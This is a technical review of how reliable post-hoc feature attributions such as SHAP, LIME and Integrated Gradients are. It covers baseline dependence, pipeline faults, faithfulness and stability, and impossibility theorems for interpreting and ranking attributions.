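# How Reliable Post-Hoc Explanations of Machine Learning Models Are

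## How post-hoc explanations are computed and what can go wrong

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine learning model made a particular prediction. A separate method produces it after the model is trained. The most common kind gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. A bank may want these numbers when its software turns down a loan, and an engineer may want them when a model scores suspiciously well in testing. The law also adds to the demand for explanations. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the European Union's data protection regulation, with its "right to explanation", and the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit.

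A model here is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a number, called the prediction. The features might be an applicant's age and income, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or the presence or absence of each word in an email. The prediction might be the probability that the applicant will repay. Some models, such as the linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$, need no separate explanation because anyone can read each feature's share off its coefficient. A neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees has far too many internal operations for that, so people use an explainer, meaning the program, with all its settings, that computes the explanation.

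*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can judge whether those reasons are sensible. The paper also cites a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. An explanation with "patient ID" at the top would reveal that a model relied on it, which an accuracy score would not.

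### Four ways to compute an attribution

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, where $\phi_i$ is the number for feature $i$. Most of the research on reliability is about four methods for computing these attributions.

The cheapest is the gradient. Hold every other feature still, nudge feature $i$ by a tiny amount, and see how fast the prediction moves:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

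For an image, the gradient gives one number per pixel, which software can draw as a heat map. But a gradient describes only how the prediction changes very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example in which the prediction equals $x$ between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though the prediction would have been 0 at $x = 0$.

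Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, requires a second input for comparison. This is the baseline $x'$, which stands in for the absence of the features; for photographs it is often an all-black image. The method travels in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has covered:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

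In the flat-curve example the feature covers a distance of 2, and its gradient is 1 over the first half of the trip and 0 over the second. The average is one half and the attribution is 1, which is exactly the gap between the prediction at 2 and the prediction at 0. That always happens. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, a property with the name completeness. (A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so in practice it takes the gradient at somewhere between 20 and 300 points on the line.)

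LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no gradients and no access to the model's insides. The method of Ribeiro and colleagues begins by cutting the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels. It then makes a large number of altered copies, say 5,000, each with a random selection of parts switched off: some words deleted, some patches greyed out. The model makes a prediction for every copy. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to all these predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If $z$ is a copy, $z'$ its list of on/off switches and $g$ the linear model, then LIME picks the $g$ that minimises

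$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as "local". The user also limits how many parts can appear in the explanation. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that switching patches on and off cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the cue is not in any one patch. They also noted that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will match it.

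SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows its formula from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. Let the staff arrive one at a time in random order, note how much the profit rises when employee $i$ walks in, and average that rise over all possible orders. The result is the employee's Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put features in the place of employees and the prediction in the place of profit:

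$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is the set of features that have already arrived, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. SHAP values, like Integrated Gradients, satisfy completeness.

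The sum runs over about a million groups when there are only 20 features, so most SHAP software works from a sample. The common version, Kernel SHAP, is like LIME in that it fits a linear model to predictions, in this case for a sample of groups. It weights the groups so that the fit would return the exact Shapley values if it included all of them. For collections of decision trees, there is a fast exact method.

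Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, produces a coarse heat map of the regions that favoured a class. It weights the internal maps of a late network layer by their average gradients and adds them together. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction, instead of assigning scores. For example, it might give the credit score at which a rejected applicant would have got the loan.

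### What the baseline does

The SHAP formula uses the model's output on subsets of its inputs, but a model with ten inputs cannot run on only seven. $v(S)$ is therefore undefined until someone chooses values for the missing inputs. The baseline again supplies these values, and a very small model is enough to show how much the SHAP values depend on it.

Suppose $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$ and we want to explain its prediction of 1 at the point $(1,1)$, using $(0,0)$ as the baseline. We change the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, which can be done in two orders. If we change feature 1 first, the prediction stays at 0, since $f(0,0) = f(1,0) = 0$, so feature 1 gets no credit. Changing feature 2 then raises the prediction to 1, so feature 2 gets all the credit. In the opposite order, feature 1 gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature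 0.5.

Now let the baseline be $(0,1)$. Feature 2 has the value 1 whether it is present or absent, so adding it never changes the prediction. Adding feature 1 raises the prediction from $f(0,1) = 0$ to $f(1,1) = 1$ in both orders. SHAP therefore assigns 1 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2.

Both calculations use the same model and input, and neither contains a mistake. One compares the input with a case in which both features are zero, the other with a case in which only feature 1 is zero. Similarly, the right answer to "Why did you take the train?" depends on whether the alternative was driving or staying at home. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use a mirror image of this example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour. They consider it a failure only when a researcher does not state the baseline or presents the result as the one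 true attribution.

The other methods give the following attributions for features 1 and 2 at the same point:

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (uses no baseline) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| LIME, with σ = 1 | 0.73 and 0.73 | 1 and 0 |
| SHAP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The LIME row assumes that each of the four on/off combinations enters the fit once, with ordinary straight-line distance. Its value of 0.73 depends heavily on the neighbourhood width $\sigma$. The exact value is $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which approaches 0.5 as the neighbourhood widens and 1, the value the gradient gives, as it shrinks. Interpreting a LIME score therefore requires knowing the width, which few readers of a LIME chart will know.

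A single baseline can look arbitrary. Users of SHAP usually supply a set of baselines, called the background data, which is often a sample of the training data. The explainer averages over this set. If half the background points are $(0,0)$ and half are $(0,1)$, the attributions are 0.75 and 0.25.

The explainer must still choose how to draw the missing values from the background data. It can ignore the features that are present (the marginal approach) or draw only values that plausibly go with them (the conditional approach). Suppose a model is $f = x_1$, and in the data $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$, which is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At $(1,1)$ the marginal approach gives 0.5 to feature 1 and nothing to feature 2, which the model does not use. The conditional approach gives 0.25 to each, because learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$ too. Someone auditing a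 model for its use of race would want the marginal answer, while someone who wants to know which facts about a person carry information about the prediction might prefer the conditional one. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional approach but then assumed independent features to make the computation practical, which amounts to the marginal approach. The term "interventional" often means marginal, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a scheme that fills in missing values according to a causal model of the data.

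Defenders of SHAP and Integrated Gradients often appeal to uniqueness theorems, which state that only one formula has a certain list of attractive properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims for Integrated Gradients, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved four new versions. But the theorems do not determine which baseline to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the uniqueness result for SHAP meaningless in practice, since different ways of filling in missing features lead to very different attributions. That is a little harsh, because the theorem does identify a single formula once the user has fixed $v$, but it does not help the user choose $v$, which is the choice that matters most.

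### Where faults enter the pipeline

The pipeline that produces an explanation has several parts: the raw data, data preparation, one or more models, the explainer, and the chart or sentence the reader sees. Each part can fail in its own way.

An explanation can change with how facts about people are coded as numbers, even when the facts are the same. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which gender is one of three features, with an all-zeros baseline. If the data codes men as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If it codes men as 1, an equivalent model gives the same man's gender an attribution of −10. Grouping values can have a similar effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wrongly rejects Ann, who is 30. She is young for this lender's customers, so her age gets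 a high attribution. When the lender reruns the explainer with ages grouped into "below 50" and "50 and above", Ann falls in the usual group and her age appears to matter little, though the classifier and the rejection are the same as before. Splitting a category into several yes/no columns causes a milder problem, because an explanation may attribute a low cancer risk both to "non-smoker: yes" and to "smoker: no". Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions for such columns and use the total.

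An explanation may look wrong because the model itself is at fault. If a classifier of X-rays relies on a watermark in the corner, a good explanation will highlight the watermark, and a reader may wrongly blame the explanation method. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, or either from side effects of altering the data, so they turned to axioms. Explanations can also be incomplete when a pipeline contains several models. If one model computes a "risk score" and passes it to another, an explanation of the final model can show that the risk score mattered but leave out everything that went into it.

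Besides the baseline, random sampling can also affect the explainer step: LIME and Kernel SHAP both draw random samples, so a different random seed can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) is an early warning that LIME's procedure has several such sources of uncertainty. The altered inputs can also cause problems. A photograph with grey holes, or a loan application that combines one person's age with another's mortgage, may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output for such an input may have little to do with its ordinary behaviour.

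The last step is presentation, which can also mislead. SHAP charts conventionally sort features by the size of their attributions and ignore the sign, so the top bar may show the feature that lowered the prediction most. Software may also clip, rescale or smooth the numbers, or cut the list off after ten features. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to disclose all such steps. Readers can also misinterpret the results, most often by treating an attribution as a forecast of how the prediction will change if the feature changes. In the $x_1 \cdot x_2$ example, SHAP with the zero baseline gave feature 1 an attribution of 0.5, but raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 raises the prediction by 1. Completeness does not prevent this mistake, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how far the problem extends.

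### Faithfulness and stability

People mean at least two things when they call an explanation reliable. One is faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what the model computes. Another is stability, which is how little the explanation changes when the input, the random seed or the training run changes in a way that should not matter.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned both into measurements. For faithfulness they alter the input by some amount $I$, use the attribution to predict how far the output will move, and average the squared error over many alterations:

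$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The stability measure is the largest change in the attribution among all inputs within a small distance of the original. A useless explainer can easily get a perfect result. For example, if an explainer prints "age 0.2, income 0.1" for every applicant, whatever the model does, the largest change is zero.

A faithful explainer sometimes has to return different explanations for nearly identical inputs. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that first splits on the value of one feature. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, which may use quite different features from there on. Requiring the explanations to be stable in this case would make at least one of them wrong.

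How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, hold that similar inputs should receive similar explanations, but they question whether this applies when the model itself is erratic. They suggest that for debugging, an exact trace of whatever influenced the output, including noise, is probably right. For understanding the phenomenon behind the data, they would want the explanation to be even more stable than the model. This second use is legitimate, but a smooth explanation of an erratic model may hide the erratic behavior an auditor needs to find.

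How faithful an attribution is also depends on which change in the input it is used to predict. In the multiplication example, moving from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$ lowers the output by 1. SHAP's attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 predict this drop exactly, while the gradient's 1 and 1 predict a drop of 2. Moving only to $(0.9, 0.9)$ lowers the output by 0.19. Here the gradient is nearly right, predicting a drop of 0.2, while SHAP predicts only 0.1.

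A changed explanation is therefore not always an error. Retraining may produce a model that predicts equally well but relies on different features, in which case the explanation should change. A rejected applicant's official reasons may then depend on which training run the bank kept. Changing the baseline or the neighbourhood width also changes what the explanation measures. The explainer is clearly at fault only when its results vary between runs while the model, the input and all the settings stay fixed.

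Researchers have several kinds of evidence on how often post-hoc explanations go wrong. Proofs establish what a method cannot guarantee, though the method may do better on models used in practice than in the worst case. Controlled experiments change one part of the pipeline, or plant a known fault, and measure the effect on particular models and datasets. Real models have no known correct explanations to compare against, so some researchers check whether the tests of reliability are themselves reliable. Surveys and case reports describe how people use explanations at work, but can seldom establish whether those explanations were right.

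## Mathematical limits on feature attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method that is both complete and linear, using a feature's attribution to predict how the model's output will respond to a change in that feature can be as unreliable as guessing. When a model is a sum of functions of single features, such as $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, a linear method gives feature 1 the attribution it would get if $f_1$ were the whole model.

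### Predicting the effect of a change

One feature is enough to show the difficulty. Completeness then leaves a method no freedom, because the only attribution has to equal the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Here are four one-feature models, with the baseline at 0 and the explanation at $x = 1$:

| Model | Prediction at 0 | Prediction at 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising $x$ a little above 1 |
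|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | prediction rises |
| Rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls with slope −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | prediction falls |
| Falls to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, then rises with slope 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | prediction rises |
| Falls to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, then rises with slope 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | prediction rises |

The top two models get the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. The bottom two match $f(x) = x$ everywhere above 0.5, yet their attributions are 0 and −1. In practice, people often take an attribution of zero to mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trial entry rules in which Liu and colleagues drew that conclusion from Shapley values close to zero.

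To turn such examples into a theorem, they treat the reader of an explanation as someone running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with feature $j$ near the input, and the alternative that it falls. The reader sees the full list of attributions and then keeps or rejects the null, possibly with the help of a coin. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ is the set of models for which the null is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set for which the alternative is true, then

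$$\text{specificity} = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \Pr[\text{keep the null}], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} \Pr[\text{reject the null}]$$

The minimum is what makes this a worst-case standard: a reading rule gets credit only for what it achieves on the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem is that no rule for reading the attributions of a complete and linear method beats this kind of guessing:

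$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The result rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. For SHAP, a single background example outside it is enough. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that behave in the chosen way inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions if they use the common ReLU units, which output either zero or their input unchanged.

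The proof generalises the table. For any local behaviour and any number $\phi$, one can build a model that uses only feature $j$, behaves as required near the input $x$, and is adjusted elsewhere so that its average prediction over the baseline is exactly $f(x) - \phi$. Completeness then implies that feature $j$ has attribution $\phi$, and linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs. The same construction gives two models with identical attributions, one rising near $x$ and one falling. A hypothesis test based on these attributions therefore rejects with the same probability $p$ in both cases, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$.

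Limiting how steep the models can be does not make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable. Both methods are also unreliable for questions about tiny changes to the input, because they still depend on what the model does at the distant baseline. The plain gradient answers these questions perfectly for a small enough neighbourhood.

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the baseline prediction among the features. It does not measure whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the prediction. Defenders of SHAP can therefore call the test unfair, but the theorem concerns readers who use SHAP values as advice on how to change a feature. A more serious doubt about the theorem's relevance is whether the outputs of trained networks rise and fall in the way the proof requires.

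Bilodeau and colleagues tested how well feature attributions predict a network's response to changes in a feature. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. They then moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction. They recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase than after a decrease, and whether it varied unusually strongly. Finally, they checked how well a cut-off on the attribution predicted these two results.

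SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

Part of this result may come from how the experimenters read the attributions. They predicted that raising a feature would raise the model's output whenever the feature's attribution exceeded the cut-off. That rule fails even on a linear model. For $f(x) = 2x$ with an average baseline of 0, the attribution at $x = -1$ is −2, although raising $x$ still raises the prediction. Dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline, $-2 / -1$, would recover the slope of 2 exactly. The rule may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with every baseline feature at its minimum than at its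 average, since almost no feature then lies below the baseline. The experiment is good evidence against the common practice of reading an attribution's sign as the direction of a feature's effect, which the paper documents in earlier work. It is weaker evidence that the attributions lack information about direction. The image results are also limited because the tests treated single pixels as features, while people look at whole regions of a heat map.

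The paper recommends testing the model directly by changing the feature and observing the output. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, any response large enough to matter must occupy at least some share $p$ of the interval of feature values being tested. The chance that $n$ random queries all miss it is at most $(1-p)^n$. For a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves by over 1% when the pixel values change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for a general search. It also requires access to the model, which a rejected loan applicant does not have.

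### Explanations that rule out too little

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be, rather than whether it answers one question about one feature. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that a reader considers possible beforehand, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The prediction at $x_0$ rules out the functions that would have predicted something else. The explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. It is informative if the remaining set of functions is less complex than before.

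Their measure of complexity comes from learning theory, where it has the name Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

The $x_i$ are random inputs, and each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A set of functions has high complexity if it usually contains one that matches these random signs. The set of straight lines through a known point has complexity above zero, because the gradient can still be chosen to fit the signs a little better. Once the gradient is also known, only one line is left, and it can't be adjusted to fit the signs, so the complexity is zero.

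An explanation can exclude some functions and still not meet the definition. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. A reader who sees a zero gradient at $x_0$ learns only that no jump passes exactly through $x_0$, and the remaining trees fit random labels as well as before. The definition also requires more than faithfulness, because an "explanation" that repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but excludes no functions.

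The main results cover four types of explanation, including anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and age over 40", where the model gives the same label to most inputs that satisfy it.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, any polynomial, or a linear function with tiny ripples | linear, or smooth with limits on both slope and curvature |
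| SHAP (marginal) | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | a decision tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that is merely some input with a different label | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree with a known maximum depth, or a function with a known maximum slope whose score at the counterfactual is also given |

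For gradients, the proof is to take whichever function fits the coins best and reshape it in a tiny region around $x_0$ until it has the required gradient at $x_0$, which can be done without changing any prediction outside that region.

SHAP uses the model's output far from $x_0$, but with two features, its values depend only on the overall average and on the outputs at points that share a coordinate with $x_0$. Those points form a cross, one horizontal and one vertical line, and randomly drawn points with continuous coordinates will miss it. A deep enough tree can give the random points any labels without changing the SHAP values, by putting a tiny leaf around each one and keeping the outputs on the cross and the overall average the same. Collecting a thousand SHAP explanations does not help, since a thousand crosses also have no area. The argument requires continuous features. If the model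 is constant on the cells of a known grid and every cell contains data, SHAP is informative for a large enough sample.

The most debatable part of the definition is that an explanation counts as informative only if it reveals something about the model at other inputs. The table's entry for sums of one-feature trees is an example. For such a sum, SHAP reports exactly how much each feature's own function adds at $x_0$, relative to its average. Most people would call this a perfect explanation, but it counts as uninformative because a deep tree's value at one age implies nothing about its value at the next. Günther and colleagues defend the definition by pointing out that explainers probe the model at other inputs anyway, and that nobody can judge an explanation algorithm from isolated cases. This is a good answer for an auditor, but it is less convincing for an applicant who only wants a breakdown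 of one score, unless that applicant also wants to know what to change.

One way to make explanations informative again is to know more about the model. For gradients, this means knowing limits on both the model's slope and its curvature, because with a limit on slope alone, the slope could still change abruptly right next to $x_0$. Counterfactuals are informative for shallow trees because these trees have few leaves. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and a counterfactual ties one of them to a known label, which leaves one fewer for fitting the coin flips.

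The other way to make explanations informative is to put more into them. A developer might guarantee that within a radius $r$ of the input, the gradient never changes by more than $\delta$ times the distance moved. Gradient explanations with that guarantee are informative for every differentiable function with a limited slope. An anchor without exceptions is informative even for trees of any depth, because every input in the region it covers gets the same label. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one is also informative for such trees, but practical software searches for a close counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it finds the nearest.

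An explanation counts as informative here if it reduces complexity at all. A boosted model of 100 trees, each six levels deep, is equivalent to a single tree of at most 600 levels. SHAP is therefore informative about the model for a reader who knows those limits, but the reduction may be far too small to be useful. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much a reader learns to future work.

### Ranking correlated features

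Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance can be faithful, stable and full at once. Overall importance here is typically the average absolute SHAP value across a dataset. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and full if it orders every pair of features without ties. Even a perfect explanation of each model would not remove this problem, because it arises from retraining.

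A lender's data might contain the same salary in two columns. If one training run produces $f = x_1$ and another produces $f = x_2$, the two models make the same prediction for every applicant. Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to column 1 in the first model and to column 2 in the second. A stable ranking must order the columns the same way for both models, and a full ranking must put one column above the other. A ranking that is both stable and full is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

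The general proof takes four lines and has the same form. It requires only that, for some pair of correlated features, there are two models whose attributions rank the features in opposite orders, a condition called the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their proof shows that the impossibility follows from the Rashomon property, but not whether a particular dataset and training method have that property.

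The argument relies on symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training procedure treats all columns alike, then every model that favours one feature has an equally accurate mirror image that favours the other. Each order occurs half the time, so any fixed order is wrong for half the models. This proportion is an average over new datasets as well as random seeds. In a single dataset, one feature will often fit slightly better by chance, and retraining on the same data may then favour it most of the time.

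One can object that the theorem blames explanations for something models do. In the salary example both SHAP explanations are correct, and it is the demand for a single ranking of two different models that fails. Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP computes the right values for each model. The result still matters to anyone who announces the top feature as a finding about lending when it is a fact about one training run. (They are wrong, however, to describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both.)

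Conditional SHAP avoids this problem when features are exact copies, because it splits the credit equally between them and both models yield a tie. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP also fails when correlated features have equal effects, but their argument applies only if at least one model has unequal conditional values, which never happens with exact copies. Their supporting experiment used a software option that, as they acknowledge, does not compute conditional SHAP exactly.

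They also estimate how lopsided the credit becomes in gradient boosting, a method that builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the trees before it. Whichever feature the first tree uses takes the shared signal. If the correlation is $\rho$, the other feature has only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of its variance left to offer. They assume that over $T$ trees the leading feature gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and the other $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$, and that attributions are proportional to splits. Dividing one by the other gives

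$$\frac{\phi_{\text{leading}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Lean confirms the division, but the split counts enter the proof as axioms. The measured ratios of split counts in XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, are quite different:

| | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.42 | 2.16 |
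| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.62 |

The formula is nearly five times too high for one-split trees at the strongest correlation and only half the measured value for the deepest trees at the weakest correlation. A single split captures at most $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing $\rho^2$ with $0.6\rho^2$ allows for this and fits the one-split trees well, but no such correction fits trees of depth 10. The formula is intended only as an order-of-magnitude guide. The ratio behaves differently for other methods. It is infinite for lasso, a form of linear regression that drops redundant features, because lasso keeps one of the pair and gives the other no weight. For a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of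 trees grows.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) as a remedy. It trains $M$ models from different random seeds, computes the average absolute SHAP values for each, and averages those across the models, without changing the model in use. If half of the lender's models use column 1 and half use column 2, both columns get the same score and tie in the ranking.

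For features that differ in importance, averaging makes the order more dependable. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between two features' average attributions and $\sigma$ the spread of that gap from model to model. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%, one needs about

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. A gap half as large as the spread requires 11, and a gap one tenth as large requires 271. If the attributions are normally distributed, no other unbiased way of combining the models needs fewer. With occasional extreme values the median can be the better choice.

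Averaging alone, however, almost never produces an exact tie. The averages of two truly interchangeable features move closer together as $M$ grows, but either feature is equally likely to be ahead. The proof of an exact tie assumes that each feature leads in the same number of models, which is impossible with the paper's recommended 25 models because 25 is an odd number. Researchers therefore have to decide when a difference is too small to report. Caraker and colleagues divide the difference by its standard error and treat any result below 1.96 as a tie.

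In their simulations with a correlation of 0.9, single models disagreed about the order of correlated features 18.7% of the time, while averages of 25 models disagreed 3.7% of the time, without any ties. That improvement is possible only if the simulated features were not perfectly interchangeable. Repeated experiments are needed to measure how often rankings flip on real datasets.

Besides requiring extra training, DASH discards the order of features within each correlated group, and with it some information about the model in use. Suppose the lender has deployed the model that uses only column 1. DASH still reports a tie, although changing column 2 would not affect any decision. The paper does not count the tie as unfaithful, because it ranks neither column above the other, but it would mislead an engineer looking for a fault in this model. For that purpose, Caraker and colleagues recommend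 the single model's SHAP values with a warning about instability. DASH is better suited to showing what models trained on these data tend to learn.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about the least favourable model in a large set, so it could hold even if attributions worked well for nearly every network in use. They anticipated this objection and also proved a result about averages for the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models.

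That figure depends heavily on the baseline. It is correct if the baseline values average zero, but the proposition doesn't include that condition. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline point of 0.8, which meets the stated conditions, the attribution is $0.36a - 0.2$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs disagree only when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 0.56, which is true of roughly 2% of the models. Disagreement is rare here because the baseline is so close to the input that the function has little room to change direction between them.

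Low curvature has the same effect as a nearby baseline, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved a version of this for a whole family of methods. They consider smooth models with $d$ features, each between 0 and 1. The method must be complete and give nothing to features the model never uses. The attributions for a sum of models must be the sum of their attributions, and a small change in the model's outputs must cause only a small change in the attributions. Every such method returns

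$$\phi = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \|r\| \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature, $M$ is the model's maximum curvature, and $L$ measures how sensitive the attributions can be to a change in the model. For a linear model, $M$ is zero and each attribution is exactly the slope times the distance from the baseline. For a gently curved model, dividing each attribution by that distance gives nearly the right slope. But the bound grows with the number of features, so for a photograph with 50,000 pixels it guarantees very little unless the curvature is very small. A function with a sharp corner, like the second model in the first table, has no finite maximum curvature.

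This fits the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which local methods did best on tabular data. They suspect that the networks trained on this data had learned fairly simple functions. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that combine low curvature with high accuracy, so low curvature is not confined to toy models.

The objection about typical models applies differently to informativeness, because Günther and colleagues proved their negative results for every function in the set, including the simplest ones. Even the gradient of a straight line is uninformative to a reader who knows only that the model is differentiable. Informativeness depends on what the reader can rule out in advance. The sets in these theorems contain wild functions that no training procedure would be likely to produce, and SHAP might well be informative for a narrower set. But the reader would have to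 learn about that restriction from a source other than the explanation, such as a developer who has verified a limit on the model's curvature.

The ranking theorem comes closest to describing ordinary practice, provided that the features really are interchangeable. The conflict then affects half of all models. It disappears when training involves no randomness and the data stay fixed, though a new batch of data can bring it back. When Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost without random sampling, all 50 seeds they tried produced identical rankings.

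The instability also disappears when one feature clearly matters more than the other. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, the flips stopped when the effects were 1.1 and 0.9, a difference of 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, the paper's simulations give conflicting results. In one, the flips stop at a difference of 0.2, while in another 19% remain at a difference of 0.7. At a correlation of 0.99, the order was still close to a coin toss with a difference of 1.

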